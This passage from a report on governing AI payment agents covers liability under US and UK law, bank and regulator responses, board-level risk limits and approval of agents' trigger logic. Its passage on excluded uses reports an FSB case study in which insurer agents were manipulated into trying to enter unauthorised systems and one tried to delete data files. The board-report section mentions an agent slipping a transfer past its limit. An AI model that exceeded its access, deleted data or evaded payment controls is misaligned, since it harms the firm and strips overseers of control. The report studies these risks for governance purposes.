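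The treasurer authorised the agent to pay that supplier any amount up to $2.5 million, so the $2 million payment was authorised even if it was based on a mistake. If the company argued that nobody had authorised it and a court agreed, the bank could still rely on the signature check.

Article 4A has a separate rule for payments sent by mistake to the wrong recipient, for too much money, or more than once. The rule helps the company only if the company and the bank had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, and the company can prove that it followed the procedure and that the bank would have caught the error by following it too. Here the bank had agreed only to check signatures, so the company owes the full $2 million.

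It is also too late for the company to cancel the transfer on its own. A cancellation takes effect if the bank receives it with a reasonable opportunity to act before accepting the order, and the company's bank accepts an order by executing it. Once the order is executed, the company needs its bank's consent or a payment-system rule that allows cancellation, and the banks further along the chain must also reverse their steps. The company's remaining option is to claim the extra $1.8 million from the supplier under the law on mistaken payments. A solvent supplier that wants to keep the customer will probably return it. If the supplier is bankrupt, the company may recover very little.

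Small changes to the facts or the bank agreement would produce different results.

| Change to the example | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The bank had agreed to hold any payment above three times the supplier's previous largest, and failed to | The company owes $200,000, and the bank pursues the supplier for the rest |
| The company had instructed the bank in writing to refuse the agent's orders above $500,000, and the bank accepted this one | The bank probably has to refund the payment |
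| A thief signed the order with a key stolen from the company's server | The company bears the loss if the procedure was reasonable and the bank followed it |
| A thief broke into the bank's own systems, with no access or information from the company | The bank refunds the payment with interest |
| An outside messaging service changed $200,000 to $2 million on the way to the bank | The company owes $2 million and has to claim against the service |

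The written instruction is the easiest of these for a company to arrange, because it requires no change to the agent, only a limit that the bank can apply. A bank that knows about the limit would struggle to argue later that the agent had authority to exceed it. But the bank may ignore an instruction that conflicts with its customer agreement or arrives too late to act on, so the company should settle the limit before the agent goes live.

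If the company does not take ordinary care to spot an unauthorised payment and report it within a reasonable time, at most 90 days after the bank notifies it, the company still gets its refund but loses the interest.

### When a customer's agent pays

Consumers have stronger protection under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, which limits their losses from unauthorised transfers, often to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card promptly. But the limit does not normally apply if the customer gave the card or login to the person who made the transfer and had not yet told the bank that this person was no longer allowed to use it. Goodwin applies this exception to AI agents, even those that exceed what the customer intended, and regards the question of liability between customer and bank as largely settled. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic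 AI Payments* (2026) likewise warned that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes.

Crowell & Moring are rightly more cautious. They argue that giving an agent access does not by itself decide whether a disputed transfer was authorised, because the customer's instructions, the method of access and the agent's operator all matter. The exception was written for people who borrow a card, so a court has to decide whether the company operating the agent is such a person or whether the agent is the customer's tool. The question is harder still when the agent is hijacked, since the customer gave access to the agent and not to the hacker.

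Several banks responded in October 2026 by blocking or limiting AI agents. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab do not let outside agents log in with a customer's credentials to move money, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). Bank of America is limiting agents' access until it works out who is liable, and believes a person should approve transfers out of an account, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026).

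Wells Fargo chose contract terms instead. Since 24 November, it may treat requests made through a customer's AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, according to Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). JPMorgan Chase has adopted a similar term from January 2027, in addition to its block. These terms may have limited effect, because federal law does not let consumers sign away their rights over electronic transfers. If a transfer is legally unauthorised, a clause calling it authorised should not change that. This restriction does not protect a manufacturer under Article 4A, though that law sets its own limits on what the parties can change by agreement.

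### What a vendor contract can and cannot shift

A company that buys its payment agent from a vendor may be able to recover some of the loss. If the agent broke a limit that the vendor promised in the contract, the company has a fairly simple claim. Disputes are harder when nobody specified what the agent should do. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight matching every instruction but leaves only an hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch the connection. Similarly, a company might tell its agent to pay early whenever a supplier offers a discount, and the agent might then pay an invoice the company was disputing. According to Goodwin, no statute settles such cases, so they depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

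Even a company with a good claim may recover little, because software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If the manufacturer pays $120,000 a year for its agent under such a contract, the vendor would owe at most $120,000 of a $1.8 million loss. Large customers can negotiate a higher cap for payment errors, but small ones usually have to accept the vendor's terms or find another vendor.

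A firm cannot transfer a regulatory duty by contract. Suppose a vendor's AI agent sends a bank's money to a company under US sanctions. The vendor might agree to reimburse the fine, but the bank made the payment and violated the sanctions. Crowell & Moring point out that using AI changes neither a bank's legal obligations nor the standard for violating them. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) attributes the same position to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which does not let firms outsource responsibility to vendors or algorithms.

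### Directors and officers in Delaware

It is harder to decide which individual should answer for a transfer. The $2 million order could be wrong even if every approved control worked as designed: the cap held, the supplier was on the approved list, the bank verified the signature and the log recorded each step. In this example, an alert reached the analyst on duty only after the money had left.

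Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. These are called *Caremark* suits, after a 1996 decision of the state's Court of Chancery about a healthcare company. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank's money-laundering controls, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors fail in this duty if they make no attempt to set up a reporting or control system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Either way, the shareholders must show that the directors were not just careless but acted in bad faith, meaning that they knew they were not doing their job.

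*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that shareholders can sometimes get past that barrier. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. For a payments company, the equivalent is probably control over customers' money. If its board never received reports on the payments its AI agents made, the directors would have reason to worry about a similar claim.

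The manufacturer's directors are much safer. They had a control system and ignored no warnings. The loss was also a business loss, not a breach of law, and Delaware courts have been reluctant to use oversight claims to second-guess business risks. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed such claims against Citigroup's directors over the bank's subprime mortgage losses. The answer could change if the board had done nothing after hearing that the agent misread a dozen invoices last quarter, especially if some of those payments broke the law.

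In January 2023, the Court of Chancery made explicit that officers owe a similar duty when it refused to dismiss a claim against McDonald's former head of human resources over sexual harassment at the company. The duty generally covers an officer's own area and includes passing serious warnings upward. It would therefore apply to the treasurer or the chief technology officer, who are more likely than the board to see the agent's error reports. Officers, too, are liable only if they acted in bad faith. The court later dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors, who had responded to the warnings they received.

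Officers can also owe damages for grossly negligent decisions, which directors usually avoid because Delaware companies can exempt them. Companies cannot exempt officers from those damages in suits on the company's behalf. A treasurer who gave an agent a $2.5 million cap without anyone testing how the agent read invoices could be liable, even if the cap worked as intended. A treasurer who based the cap on sensible tests is unlikely to be held liable, though the company can still judge the decision poor and replace the treasurer.

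### Certifying internal controls

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify each quarterly and annual report. They must also confirm that they are responsible for internal controls and have told the auditors and the audit committee about serious weaknesses. The annual report also includes management's assessment of controls over financial reporting. An executive who wilfully certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison.

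Since 1977, US securities law has required public companies to maintain controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". A person who approves a single payment gives specific authorisation. A treasurer who lets an AI agent pay any approved supplier up to $2.5 million gives general authorisation, so the law does not require a person to approve each transfer. But someone in management must have approved that class of transfer, and the company should be able to show who.

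In the $2 million case, the certification is probably true. If the accountants correctly record the payment and the $1.8 million that the supplier owes back, investors get accurate accounts and the executives have hidden nothing.

The controls may still have been inadequate. Under US auditing standards, a control can operate as designed and still be deficient because the design was wrong. A cap of $2.5 million lets through a tenfold error on a $200,000 invoice, and apparently no one required the agent to compare the amount with the purchase order. The severity of the deficiency depends on what could reasonably happen, not only on the actual loss. A single error of $1.8 million hardly matters to a company with $5 billion in revenue. But if the same flaw could produce fifty such errors, and the monthly reconciliation would not catch them before the accounts closed, management might have to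 disclose a material weakness.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission took a similar view of payments made by people. In 2018 it reported on nine companies that had together lost nearly $100 million to fraudsters who posed by email as executives or suppliers. Employees had often misunderstood existing controls. The commission brought no charges, but it told companies to consider such fraud when designing their accounting controls. An AI agent that reads invoices and supplier emails is exposed to the same fraud and could make many fraudulent payments in an hour.

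### The UK's Senior Managers regime

Britain assigns responsibility to named people before anything goes wrong. Under the Senior Managers regime, introduced in 2016 after the financial crisis, a bank gives each senior manager a written statement of their areas of responsibility, and regulators approve most appointments. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can act against the manager for failing to take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. The regulator has to prove that the manager failed to take those steps, and a bad outcome alone is not enough.

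It is not always clear which manager is responsible for an AI agent. Regulators told Parliament's Treasury Committee that they see no need for a dedicated AI role. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, expects attention in many firms to fall on the chief operations function, because that role normally covers technology. An agent that moves cash between subsidiaries also involves the finance director, who answers for the money, and possibly a head of payments. The PRA's statement on model risk adds a named manager for models, but the agent may not count as a model. Unless the firm's written statements cover the agent, each manager can claim that another is responsible.

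A manager in the $2 million case would probably pass the "reasonable steps" test. If a bank's agent overpaid one of the bank's own suppliers, the bank may not have broken any rule, in which case the manager has no breach to answer for. If the agent had overpaid from a customer's account, the bank may well have broken one, but the manager could show that the cap, supplier list and alerts all worked. The regulator would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on those controls, and in particular whether the manager had asked how the agent handled misread amounts and what would happen if an alert came too late.

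In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a failed computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its main IT supplier properly, including by checking whether the supplier was ready. A senior manager who accepts a vendor's assurance that its payment agent is safe, without asking for evidence, might be in a similar position.

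Enforcement of this kind is rare. Mondaq's *The King's Speech* says there have been no cases under the regime's statutory Duty of Responsibility, the power described above. The PRA fined Abarca under a separate conduct rule that also requires reasonable steps.

The FCA's *The Mills Review* (2026), which looks at how AI may change retail finance, concluded that the regime works effectively while people use AI as a tool or make the decision themselves. Oversight becomes more difficult once AI prepares an action and a person only authorises it. When AI acts and a person only monitors, accountability remains formally clear but is harder to exercise, because a manager may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. Respondents wanted clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps, and the review agreed that this could give firms more confidence to use autonomous systems.

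The regime is also changing for reasons unrelated to AI. A first set of reforms took effect between April and July 2026. On 22 October the FCA and the PRA proposed a second set, which would abolish the separate certification of less senior staff and let firms fill some senior roles, including head of internal audit, by notifying the regulator rather than seeking its approval. According to A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026), the notified managers would keep the same personal duties. National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026) reports that the consultation runs until 22 January 2027 and that the regulators plan to bring in new rules in the second half of that year. Many of the changes also need an act of Parliament.

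The regulators propose removing a catch-all role called "other overall responsibility", which firms have used for areas that no other senior manager covers. A firm that gave its payment operations to someone in that role would have to move those operations to another senior manager, who may have a wider portfolio and know less about the payment agent. The proposals would also let managers rely more on delegation to show that they took reasonable steps. That is practical in a large bank, but it makes the records of who delegated what more important.

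The regime does not currently cover regulated payments firms, a large gap that the proposals do not appear to close. A payment company that runs agents for its customers therefore has no senior manager who is accountable to the regulator in this way, although the firm still answers to the regulator.

### Is there an accountability gap?

Some philosophers think cases like the $2 million order leave nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because their makers and operators cannot predict what they will do and so cannot fairly be held responsible for it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021), whose work the FCA's review cites, divided the problem into several gaps. One concerns culpability, or whether anyone deserves blame. Others concern whether anyone can explain to the people affected, or to the public, what happened.

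The argument depends on the ordinary idea that a person is at fault only if they could have foreseen the harm and prevented it. The treasurer set the cap but never saw the invoice. A developer wrote the agent's instructions months earlier. The company that trained the underlying model had never heard of the supplier, and the analyst on duty received the alert after the money had gone. None of them chose this payment or could have predicted it.

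Firms may respond by blaming whoever was closest to the transfer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. Blaming the analyst, the obvious candidate here, would be unfair and would leave the cap and the agent's instructions unchanged.

The person who approved the agent's logic and limits should answer for that decision. The treasurer could not have foreseen this particular payment but could have foreseen that some payments would be wrong. Suppose the agent pays 20,000 invoices a year, and tests found one serious misreading in every 10,000. The treasurer should expect about two a year. With a cap of $2.5 million, each could cost nearly that much. A cap of $250,000 would reduce the largest possible loss from one payment by 90%, but a person would have to approve the larger invoices. Whoever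 chose the higher cap accepted the possibility of a $1.8 million overpayment in exchange for less manual work, and can fairly be asked why.

This approach also avoids judging people by luck. If two treasurers approve the same agent with the same tests and the same cap, and only one treasurer's agent misreads an invoice, both treasurers deserve the same verdict. The Delaware and UK rules fit this approach fairly well because they apply to what a person set up, knew and ignored, not only to the transfer that went wrong.

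There are good objections to holding the person who approved the system responsible for its transfers. The approver may not understand the system. Signing anyway is then a fault, though the people who gave the approver a reassuring summary that left out the error rate may share it. The system may also have changed since the approval. If the treasurer signed in January and the vendor replaced the underlying model in March, nobody approved the agent that misread the invoice in April. Responsibility can rest with an approver only if significant changes go back to someone for approval, so the rules for signing off trigger logic are important. Some failures also come from several agents interacting, and testing may not have revealed them. An approver can still answer for giving a system control of so much money when nobody could estimate its errors, but is less to blame.

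So approval closes part of the gap. Somebody has to explain the decision, and a firm or a court can find fault if the decision was careless. But a transfer can still go wrong without anybody deserving punishment. If the tests were sound, the cap was sensible and the error was one of the two expected that year, the company bears the loss, as it does when a careful clerk types an extra zero.

The gap is much wider in firms where nobody made that decision. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) describes examples of good and poor practice that the FCA published in October 2026. Some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding how to govern them. When problems appeared, staff had no clear way to raise them or challenge decisions, and governance added afterwards left gaps in accountability. The difficulty in those firms had much more to do with the fact that no one had been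 asked to approve the AI than with how unpredictable it was.

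## What should the board decide, and what may management decide?

A person can fairly be held accountable for approving a payment system only if the firm gave them the authority to approve it. That authority starts with the board. Delaware law, for example, puts a company's business under its board's direction. Directors cannot approve every invoice, so they keep a few decisions and delegate the rest in writing.

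### From the board to the system

*Reserved matters* are the decisions a board keeps. They usually include the annual budget, acquisitions, large borrowings and any change to the rules for delegating. The board delegates the rest through a *delegation policy*, often a single table showing which officers may commit the firm's money, for what purposes and up to what amount. At the manufacturer whose agent overpaid a supplier, the board might reserve anything above $50 million and leave smaller sums to the chief executive. The chief executive might give the chief financial officer authority up to $20 million, and the chief financial officer might give the treasurer authority up to $5 million. Officers cannot delegate more authority than they hold, and can delegate only where the policy allows.

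A good policy separates the power to commit money from the power to release it. A buyer who signs a purchase order commits the firm to pay, and someone else later instructs the bank to release the money. The bank keeps its own list of people who may give that instruction, called a bank mandate. An AI agent that pays supplier invoices needs only the power to release money that a buyer has already committed. An agent that hedges a currency position commits the firm to a new contract, so it needs both powers.

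When the treasurer connects an agent, it's better to leave the authority with the treasurer and record the agent as a means of using it than to list the agent in the table as another holder of authority, next to the treasury manager. Unlike an agent, the treasurer can explain a decision, be disciplined for it or refuse to take it on.

The limits also need rewriting, because firms set them with people in mind. A treasury manager with a limit of $2 million per payment might approve ten payments a day, or about $20 million at most. An agent with the same limit that sends one payment a minute could send $2.88 billion in 24 hours. A manager who hears that a supplier is in dispute will probably hold the payment even if no rule requires it, but an agent may not have that information. A manager's authority also ends when the manager changes jobs, while an agent keeps its access until somebody removes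 it. The entry for an agent should therefore include a daily total, the version that the treasurer approved and a date on which the approval lapses.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates national financial authorities, told firms in its June 2026 draft guidance to treat AI as "synthetic employees". The FSB removed that line in October and now tells firms to recognise that AI agents "do not reason like humans", according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

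### The Financial Stability Board's twelve practices

The change came in the FSB's final report on the responsible adoption of AI, published on 15 October 2026. It recommends twelve voluntary practices, four on governance across the whole organisation and eight on managing individual uses of AI. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FSB describes them as a flexible framework that firms can adapt to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risks. The FSB cannot bind banks, and a manufacturer is outside its audience. But it strongly urges the boards and senior managers of financial firms to consult the practices. The law firm Skadden wrote in Mondaq's *The FSB's Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) that it expected even the draft to influence supervisors.

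The eight practices on individual uses cover a system from proposal to retirement. A firm assesses the risk of the use, selects a suitable model, looks after the data and determines how well it can explain the results. It tests and monitors performance, matches human oversight to the risk, protects the system from cyber attacks and manages its dependence on outside suppliers. The FSB strengthened the passages on agents after the consultation, and firms should now set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval.

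The four governance practices concern boards most directly. The FSB's consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), explains them at length, and the October report keeps all four.

The first is strategic direction and oversight. The board and senior management align the use of AI with the firm's business model, strategy and risk appetite, and tell the organisation what results they expect. They also set boundaries, which could include a list of prohibited uses. The draft's example is "fully automated decision-making in critical business areas". At a payments company, that would cover an agent that pays out customers' money on its own. The board should regularly check whether its approach, including any past decision not to use AI, still suits the firm, and should make sure that directors, managers and staff have the skills they need.

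Under the second practice, governance and accountability, firms define who does what. The FSB suggests building on the *three lines of defence*, a common way of dividing risk work in banks. The business unit that uses a system (the treasury, for a payment agent) manages the system's risks, a separate risk function checks that unit, and internal audit checks both. Testers and auditors must be independent of the developers and skilled enough to challenge them. A firm may run this work centrally, leave it to business units or combine the two. Leaving it entirely to the units is risky for payments, because thirty subsidiaries might each approve an agent with a modest payment limit without anyone adding up how much all thirty agents could send in one night.

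The third practice brings AI into the firm's ordinary risk management and requires a record of each use. Under the draft, the record can include approved and prohibited applications, the people accountable, test findings, and dependence on other systems or vendors. Some large international banks keep a central inventory in dedicated software, while some banks with fewer AI systems use spreadsheets. Banks that run agents also record the tools each agent can access and the guardrails around it. In the more mature organisations, reviewers "certify" an agent for use within defined boundaries, and other departments can then reuse it.

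An inventory of AI systems would fill a gap left by the US model risk guidance, under which a bank could run an agent without listing it as a model. But it would leave out automated transfers that follow a fixed rule, such as a nightly sweep. For payments, a list of everything that can move money without a person's approval, whether or not it uses AI, would be more useful.

Under the fourth practice, organisational adaptability, firms should adjust their oversight, skills and controls as AI changes. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that firms should draw on what they learn from using AI. According to the final report, agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, "especially if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts", as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). In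 payments, for example, if someone gives the manufacturer's invoice agent access to the currency dealing system, the treasurer's original approval no longer matches what the agent can do.

The practices are less helpful on which decisions belong to the board, because the draft assigns nearly everything to "the board and senior management" together. The FSB explains in a footnote that in some countries the board only supervises the executives, while in others it also sets the general framework for running the firm. An international body therefore has good reason to leave the division vague, but a firm that copies the wording into its own policy will not know whether the board or management must approve a decision.

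### What bank governance rules add

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for bank regulation. Under its *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2015), the board approves the bank's strategy, sets its risk appetite with senior management, and oversees the managers who run the bank within that risk appetite. The board may delegate some of its functions to committees but remains responsible for them. The Basel Committee also expects banks to have an approval process for new services, and a bank could reasonably put its first AI payment agent through that process.

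In the United States, the OCC's *heightened standards* for large banks carry more force, because the OCC can require a bank that falls short to submit a plan to comply. Under these standards, the board or its risk committee approves the bank's framework for governing risk. At least once a year, it also reviews and approves a written statement of risk appetite, which should include numerical limits. Directors should question management's proposals and, when necessary, oppose those that would exceed the bank's risk appetite.

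The OCC wrote its heightened standards in 2014 for banks with average total assets of $50 billion or more. In December 2025 it proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion, which would leave only the largest banks covered. A bank between the two figures needs to check which threshold is in force. Now that the agencies have withdrawn the detailed board duties in SR 11-7, a bank outside the heightened standards has little US guidance on what its directors should decide about payment systems.

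### A division of decisions

The table applies these general rules to transfers made without human review. The third column gives the support in existing guidance, and the fourth marks what is inference.

| Decision | Who decides | Support in guidance | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether any money may move unreviewed | Board | FSB draft: boards and senior managers set boundaries for AI | The board decides this itself, before the first system goes live |
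| Largest tolerable loss | Board | Basel principles and OCC heightened standards: the board approves risk appetite | A dollar ceiling for unreviewed transfers |
| Excluded uses | Board | FSB draft: risk appetite could include prohibited uses | Which payments to exclude |
| Executive who owns the matter | Board | OCC's AI framework: a bank may name accountable executives | One owner for every system that moves money |
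| Approval of each system | Management | FSB draft and OCC's AI framework: approval in stages | No board vote if the system fits the board's terms |
| Limits for each system | Management | General practice on delegation | Combined limits stay under the board's ceiling |
| Staffing and monitoring | Management | FSB draft: the board and senior managers provide resources | Management decides numbers and shifts |

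Companies often already move money without human review, through automatic sweeps that their directors may never have voted on. The board can approve these sweeps as a class, then decide separately on transfers triggered by forecasts and transfers made by AI agents.

The ceiling should apply to potential losses, because the amount a system moves is a poor guide to how much the firm could lose. The manufacturer's sweep might move $50 million between the company's own accounts in an evening, and a mistake may cost only a day's overdraft interest. An agent that sends $3 million to outside payees could lose most of it. Transfers between subsidiaries need a second test, because an empty account can prevent a subsidiary from paying wages even when the group has lost nothing.

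Suppose the board sets a ceiling of $5 million for any single failure. The invoice agent can send one payment of up to $250,000 each minute, and staff need ten minutes to stop it, so a runaway agent could send $2.5 million. The treasurer can approve these limits because the possible loss is below the ceiling. Raising the payment cap to $2.5 million would increase the possible loss to $25 million, so the treasurer would have to slow the agent down or get the board to agree to a higher ceiling. The directors can tell that this request needs their approval without assessing the invoice software.

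The board should rule out some uses altogether. The manufacturer's board might forbid any system to pay a new supplier, change a supplier's bank details or borrow money without a person's approval. The FSB's final report says banks will sometimes have to bar agents from certain actions, such as those that exceed the bank's risk appetite, according to ABC Color's *El Consejo de Estabilidad Financiera insta a los bancos a que un humano supervise la IA* (2026). Management has to enforce the board's bans in the payment system itself, where the agent cannot change them, because writing them into the agent's instructions is not enough. DIGIT describes a case study from the FSB report in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files.

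The board should also choose the accountable executive, so that no manager can pass the responsibility to another. In a manufacturer, the chief financial officer is the natural choice because most of the risk is financial. In a bank where agents work across payments, lending and customer service, the chief operating officer may be a better choice. Whoever it chooses, the board should record the name in its minutes and make sure the person accepts the job.

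Management should be free to stop any system or tighten its limits without asking the board. It should also approve individual systems. Boards may meet only every month or two, while a vendor can change its software at any time, so a board that insisted on approving each version would either delay useful fixes or approve documents it had not read. Directors would also find it harder to criticise a system they had approved.

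### One page for the board

The board needs reports to tell whether management is keeping to its terms. The FSB's draft lists material that boards can use, including risk reports, failures and the steps taken to fix them, and audit findings. It also mentions adoption measures, such as time saved and uptake by staff, which help a board judge whether AI is worth the money but do not show how much a faulty system could transfer.

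The page below is an invented quarterly report for the manufacturer. Its invoice agent still has the $250,000 cap and can send one payment a minute.

| Measure | Last quarter | This quarter | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems able to move money unreviewed | 6 | 9 | Systems connected without approval |
| Sent unreviewed to outside payees | $41 million | $68 million | Growing exposure to payments that are hard to recover |
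| Moved unreviewed between own accounts | $1.9 billion | $2.0 billion | Reliance on automation to keep subsidiaries funded |
| Transfers over a limit: blocked, sent | 14, 0 | 3, 1 | Whether the limits hold |
| Overrides, where staff stopped or changed a payment | 22 of 5,000 | 4 of 8,000 | Whether anyone is still checking |
| Errors found after payment | 3 | 11 | What monitoring missed |
| Time to stop, in the latest drill | 9 minutes | 31 minutes | Whether the stop control works in practice |
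| Largest possible loss before a stop (ceiling $5 million) | $2.25 million | $7.75 million | Whether the firm is still within the board's terms |

The last row should worry the directors most, even though the company lost very little in either quarter. The drill took 31 minutes, perhaps because the one analyst who knew the procedure was on holiday, which raised the agent's possible loss above the ceiling although its limits had not changed. Management now has to shorten the response time or lower the limits, and until it does, the company is outside the terms the board set.

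Overrides fell from 0.44% of payments to 0.05%, but staff found more errors after the money had been sent. The more likely explanation for the fall is that staff had grown used to the agent and stopped looking closely. If the errors found later had also fallen, the directors could reasonably conclude that the agent had improved.

The number of blocked transfers is ambiguous in the same way. A drop from 14 to 3 could mean that the agent makes fewer bad requests, or that someone raised the limits. The report should list every change to a limit during the quarter and who approved it. The single transfer that went through above its limit matters more than the 14 that the system blocked, because it shows that the agent or somebody else found a way around the control. The board should hear about such a transfer within a day or so, rather than in the quarterly report.

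If the treasury counts only the systems it knows about, it will miss others, such as a script that a subsidiary connected last month. A better method is to list every set of credentials that can be used to instruct the bank to make a payment, identify who or what uses each one, and compare the result with the approved list. The risk function or internal audit should do this, because the people who run the systems have an interest in finding no discrepancies.

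### Does AI need its own risk appetite?

Supervisors give different advice on whether the board should write a separate risk appetite for AI. The OCC says its framework does not require one. According to National Law Review, the FCA's examples of good practice include a clear risk appetite that guides where and how a firm deploys AI. In its draft, the FSB asks the board and senior management to consider AI risks when they set the firm's existing risk appetite, and to address them explicitly there. Skadden reads the FSB's first practice more strongly, as advice to "define AI risk appetite".

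The case for a separate statement is that it would let the board see together the risks that existing categories separate. An agent that funds subsidiaries can leave one short of cash (a liquidity risk), pay a fraudster (an operational risk) or buy too much foreign currency (a market risk). Each risk may stay within its own limit while nobody considers that one faulty update could cause all three on the same morning.

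But the company loses the same $1.8 million whether a clerk or an agent overpays the supplier. If the board tolerates $5 million of payment errors a year and then adds a separate $5 million for AI, it has doubled its tolerance without meaning to. A separate statement also invites arguments about what counts as AI. The sweep that moves a customer's mistaken $40 million would not be covered, because it follows a fixed rule. In its draft, the FSB also favours technology-neutral approaches to risk, and a statement confined to AI would not be one.

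The better solution is a single risk appetite that includes a specific limit on money moved without review, whatever technology moves it. The FSB's draft distinguishes appetite, the total amount and kinds of risk a firm will accept, from tolerance, the boundary on a specific risk. The $5 million ceiling is a tolerance. The OCC's position allows this, since a bank can add the limit to its existing risk appetite statement. A bank that uses AI widely in lending, advice and customer service may still want a separate AI statement, because harms such as unfair loan decisions are hard to express as a payment loss.

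### Do directors know enough to challenge management?

A board can approve a sensible limit on AI-triggered transfers without questioning what management says about it. Few directors have built a payment system, and the managers who want an AI agent usually understand it better than the directors they ask to approve it. The OCC's heightened standards address this partly through director training, which should cover complex products and the risks that matter most to the bank. The Basel principles call for directors to be qualified both individually and as a group.

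The FSB's draft describes some large financial groups whose directors and senior managers attended master classes on AI, developed with universities and consultants. Other firms focused on basic AI literacy and clear boundaries, such as restricting staff to specified tools. The FSB gives no evidence on whether directors who took the classes challenged management more often or more effectively. One response to its consultation asked for expectations on board-level AI literacy, going further than the draft's general reference to skills.

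Directors can do much of the job without technical knowledge. They can check the possible loss on the manufacturer's page with simple multiplication. They can also ask when staff last tested the stop control, whether the test took place at night, and who would have answered the phone. Vague answers are also important information for the board.

This approach fails when the danger lies in an assumption behind the numbers. For example, the manufacturer's estimate of two serious misreadings a year is sound only if the errors are independent. If the company's largest supplier changes the layout of its invoices, the agent might misread 400 of them in one night. A director with experience of such systems would probably ask about that, but one without it might accept the low error rate and ask nothing further.

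Relying on management to point out the weakness is unwise, because the same managers chose the measures. Boards already handle this problem in their accounts by having the external auditor report to the audit committee, which the auditor can speak to without executives present. Likewise, at least once a year, the head of internal audit or an outside tester should tell the directors, without the treasurer present, how they would make the agent send money it should not send. A firm with several autonomous systems probably also needs one director who has run large software operations, though the rest of the board should not leave every question to that person.

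A board that still does not understand the system can set a lower ceiling. The manufacturer's directors might limit the possible loss to $250,000 in the first six months. The treasurer would then have to cap each payment at a few thousand dollars or slow the agent down. People would still approve the larger invoices, and the company would give up some of the savings it had hoped for. The directors could raise the ceiling after two quarters of results and a successful drill.

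## Who should write the trigger logic, and who should approve it?

The manager who approves an automated payment system has rarely written any of its logic, and the people who wrote it usually have no authority to commit the firm's money. This causes little trouble with ordinary payments because someone with authority reviews each one and could notice if, for example, the software produced a $2 million instruction for a $200,000 order.

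Without that approver, a person last exercises judgement when approving the logic, before any payment exists. The manufacturer's invoice agent made about 8,000 payments last quarter, and nearly all relied on the approval the treasurer gave when the agent went live. A clerk who approves a bad invoice makes one mistake, but a flaw in approved logic repeats whenever the same conditions return. The firm should therefore put as much care into approving the logic as it used to spread over thousands of payments.

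Maker-checker still works, but it has to apply to the trigger logic, so that one person writes or changes the logic and another approves the new version. Anyone who can change the logic alone can in effect start payments. For example, an analyst with no payment authority could edit the agent's instructions to treat one supplier's invoices as already checked, and the agent would then pay that supplier's next invoice without checking it. Even if a firm restricts its bank logins to three people, thirty may still be able to start payments this way.

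### What can change a payment

Approving an agent means little unless the firm knows what parts it has. The table lists the parts of the invoice agent and who typically controls each, though firms differ.

| Part | A change that would alter payments | Who typically controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A developer rewrites the step that reads currency symbols | Software team or vendor |
| Thresholds | The tolerated gap between invoice and purchase order rises from 2% to 5% | Accounts payable or treasury, through a settings page |
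| Prompts | Someone adds "pay early if the supplier offers a discount" | Whoever set up the agent, sometimes office staff |
| Model version and settings | The agent moves to a newer language model | Software team or vendor |
| Data feeds | The supplier list starts to update from a subsidiary's system | Procurement or data team; outside firms for exchange rates |
| Tool permissions | The agent gains access to the currency dealing system | System administrators |
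| Vendor updates | A new feature combines several invoices into one payment | Vendor |

Firms that write software usually have a process for changing code. Changes to prompts and thresholds are more likely to escape that process because they take no programming, yet one sentence in a prompt can redirect as much money as a new program. Changes to permissions are also easy to overlook, because giving an agent a new tool leaves its code and model unchanged.

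Vendor updates are the hardest changes to see. A vendor may add AI functions to a product that a bank already uses without the bank understanding how the risk has changed, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*. The vendor may also build on another company's model, and Greenberg Traurig notes that the bank then depends on a firm it has no contract with.

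The agent's behaviour also depends on the invoices it reads, which no approver can review in advance. This is one reason to keep the limits on an agent outside the agent itself.

### Knight Capital and the eighth server

Stock trading went through the same change earlier, as Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, noted in June 2024 (ABA Banking Journal, *Hsu*, 2024). Trading software first gave people information, then helped them act, and finally traded on their behalf. Hsu said banks should settle controls and accountability before taking each of these steps with AI, because the consequences of weak controls grow steeply with each step.

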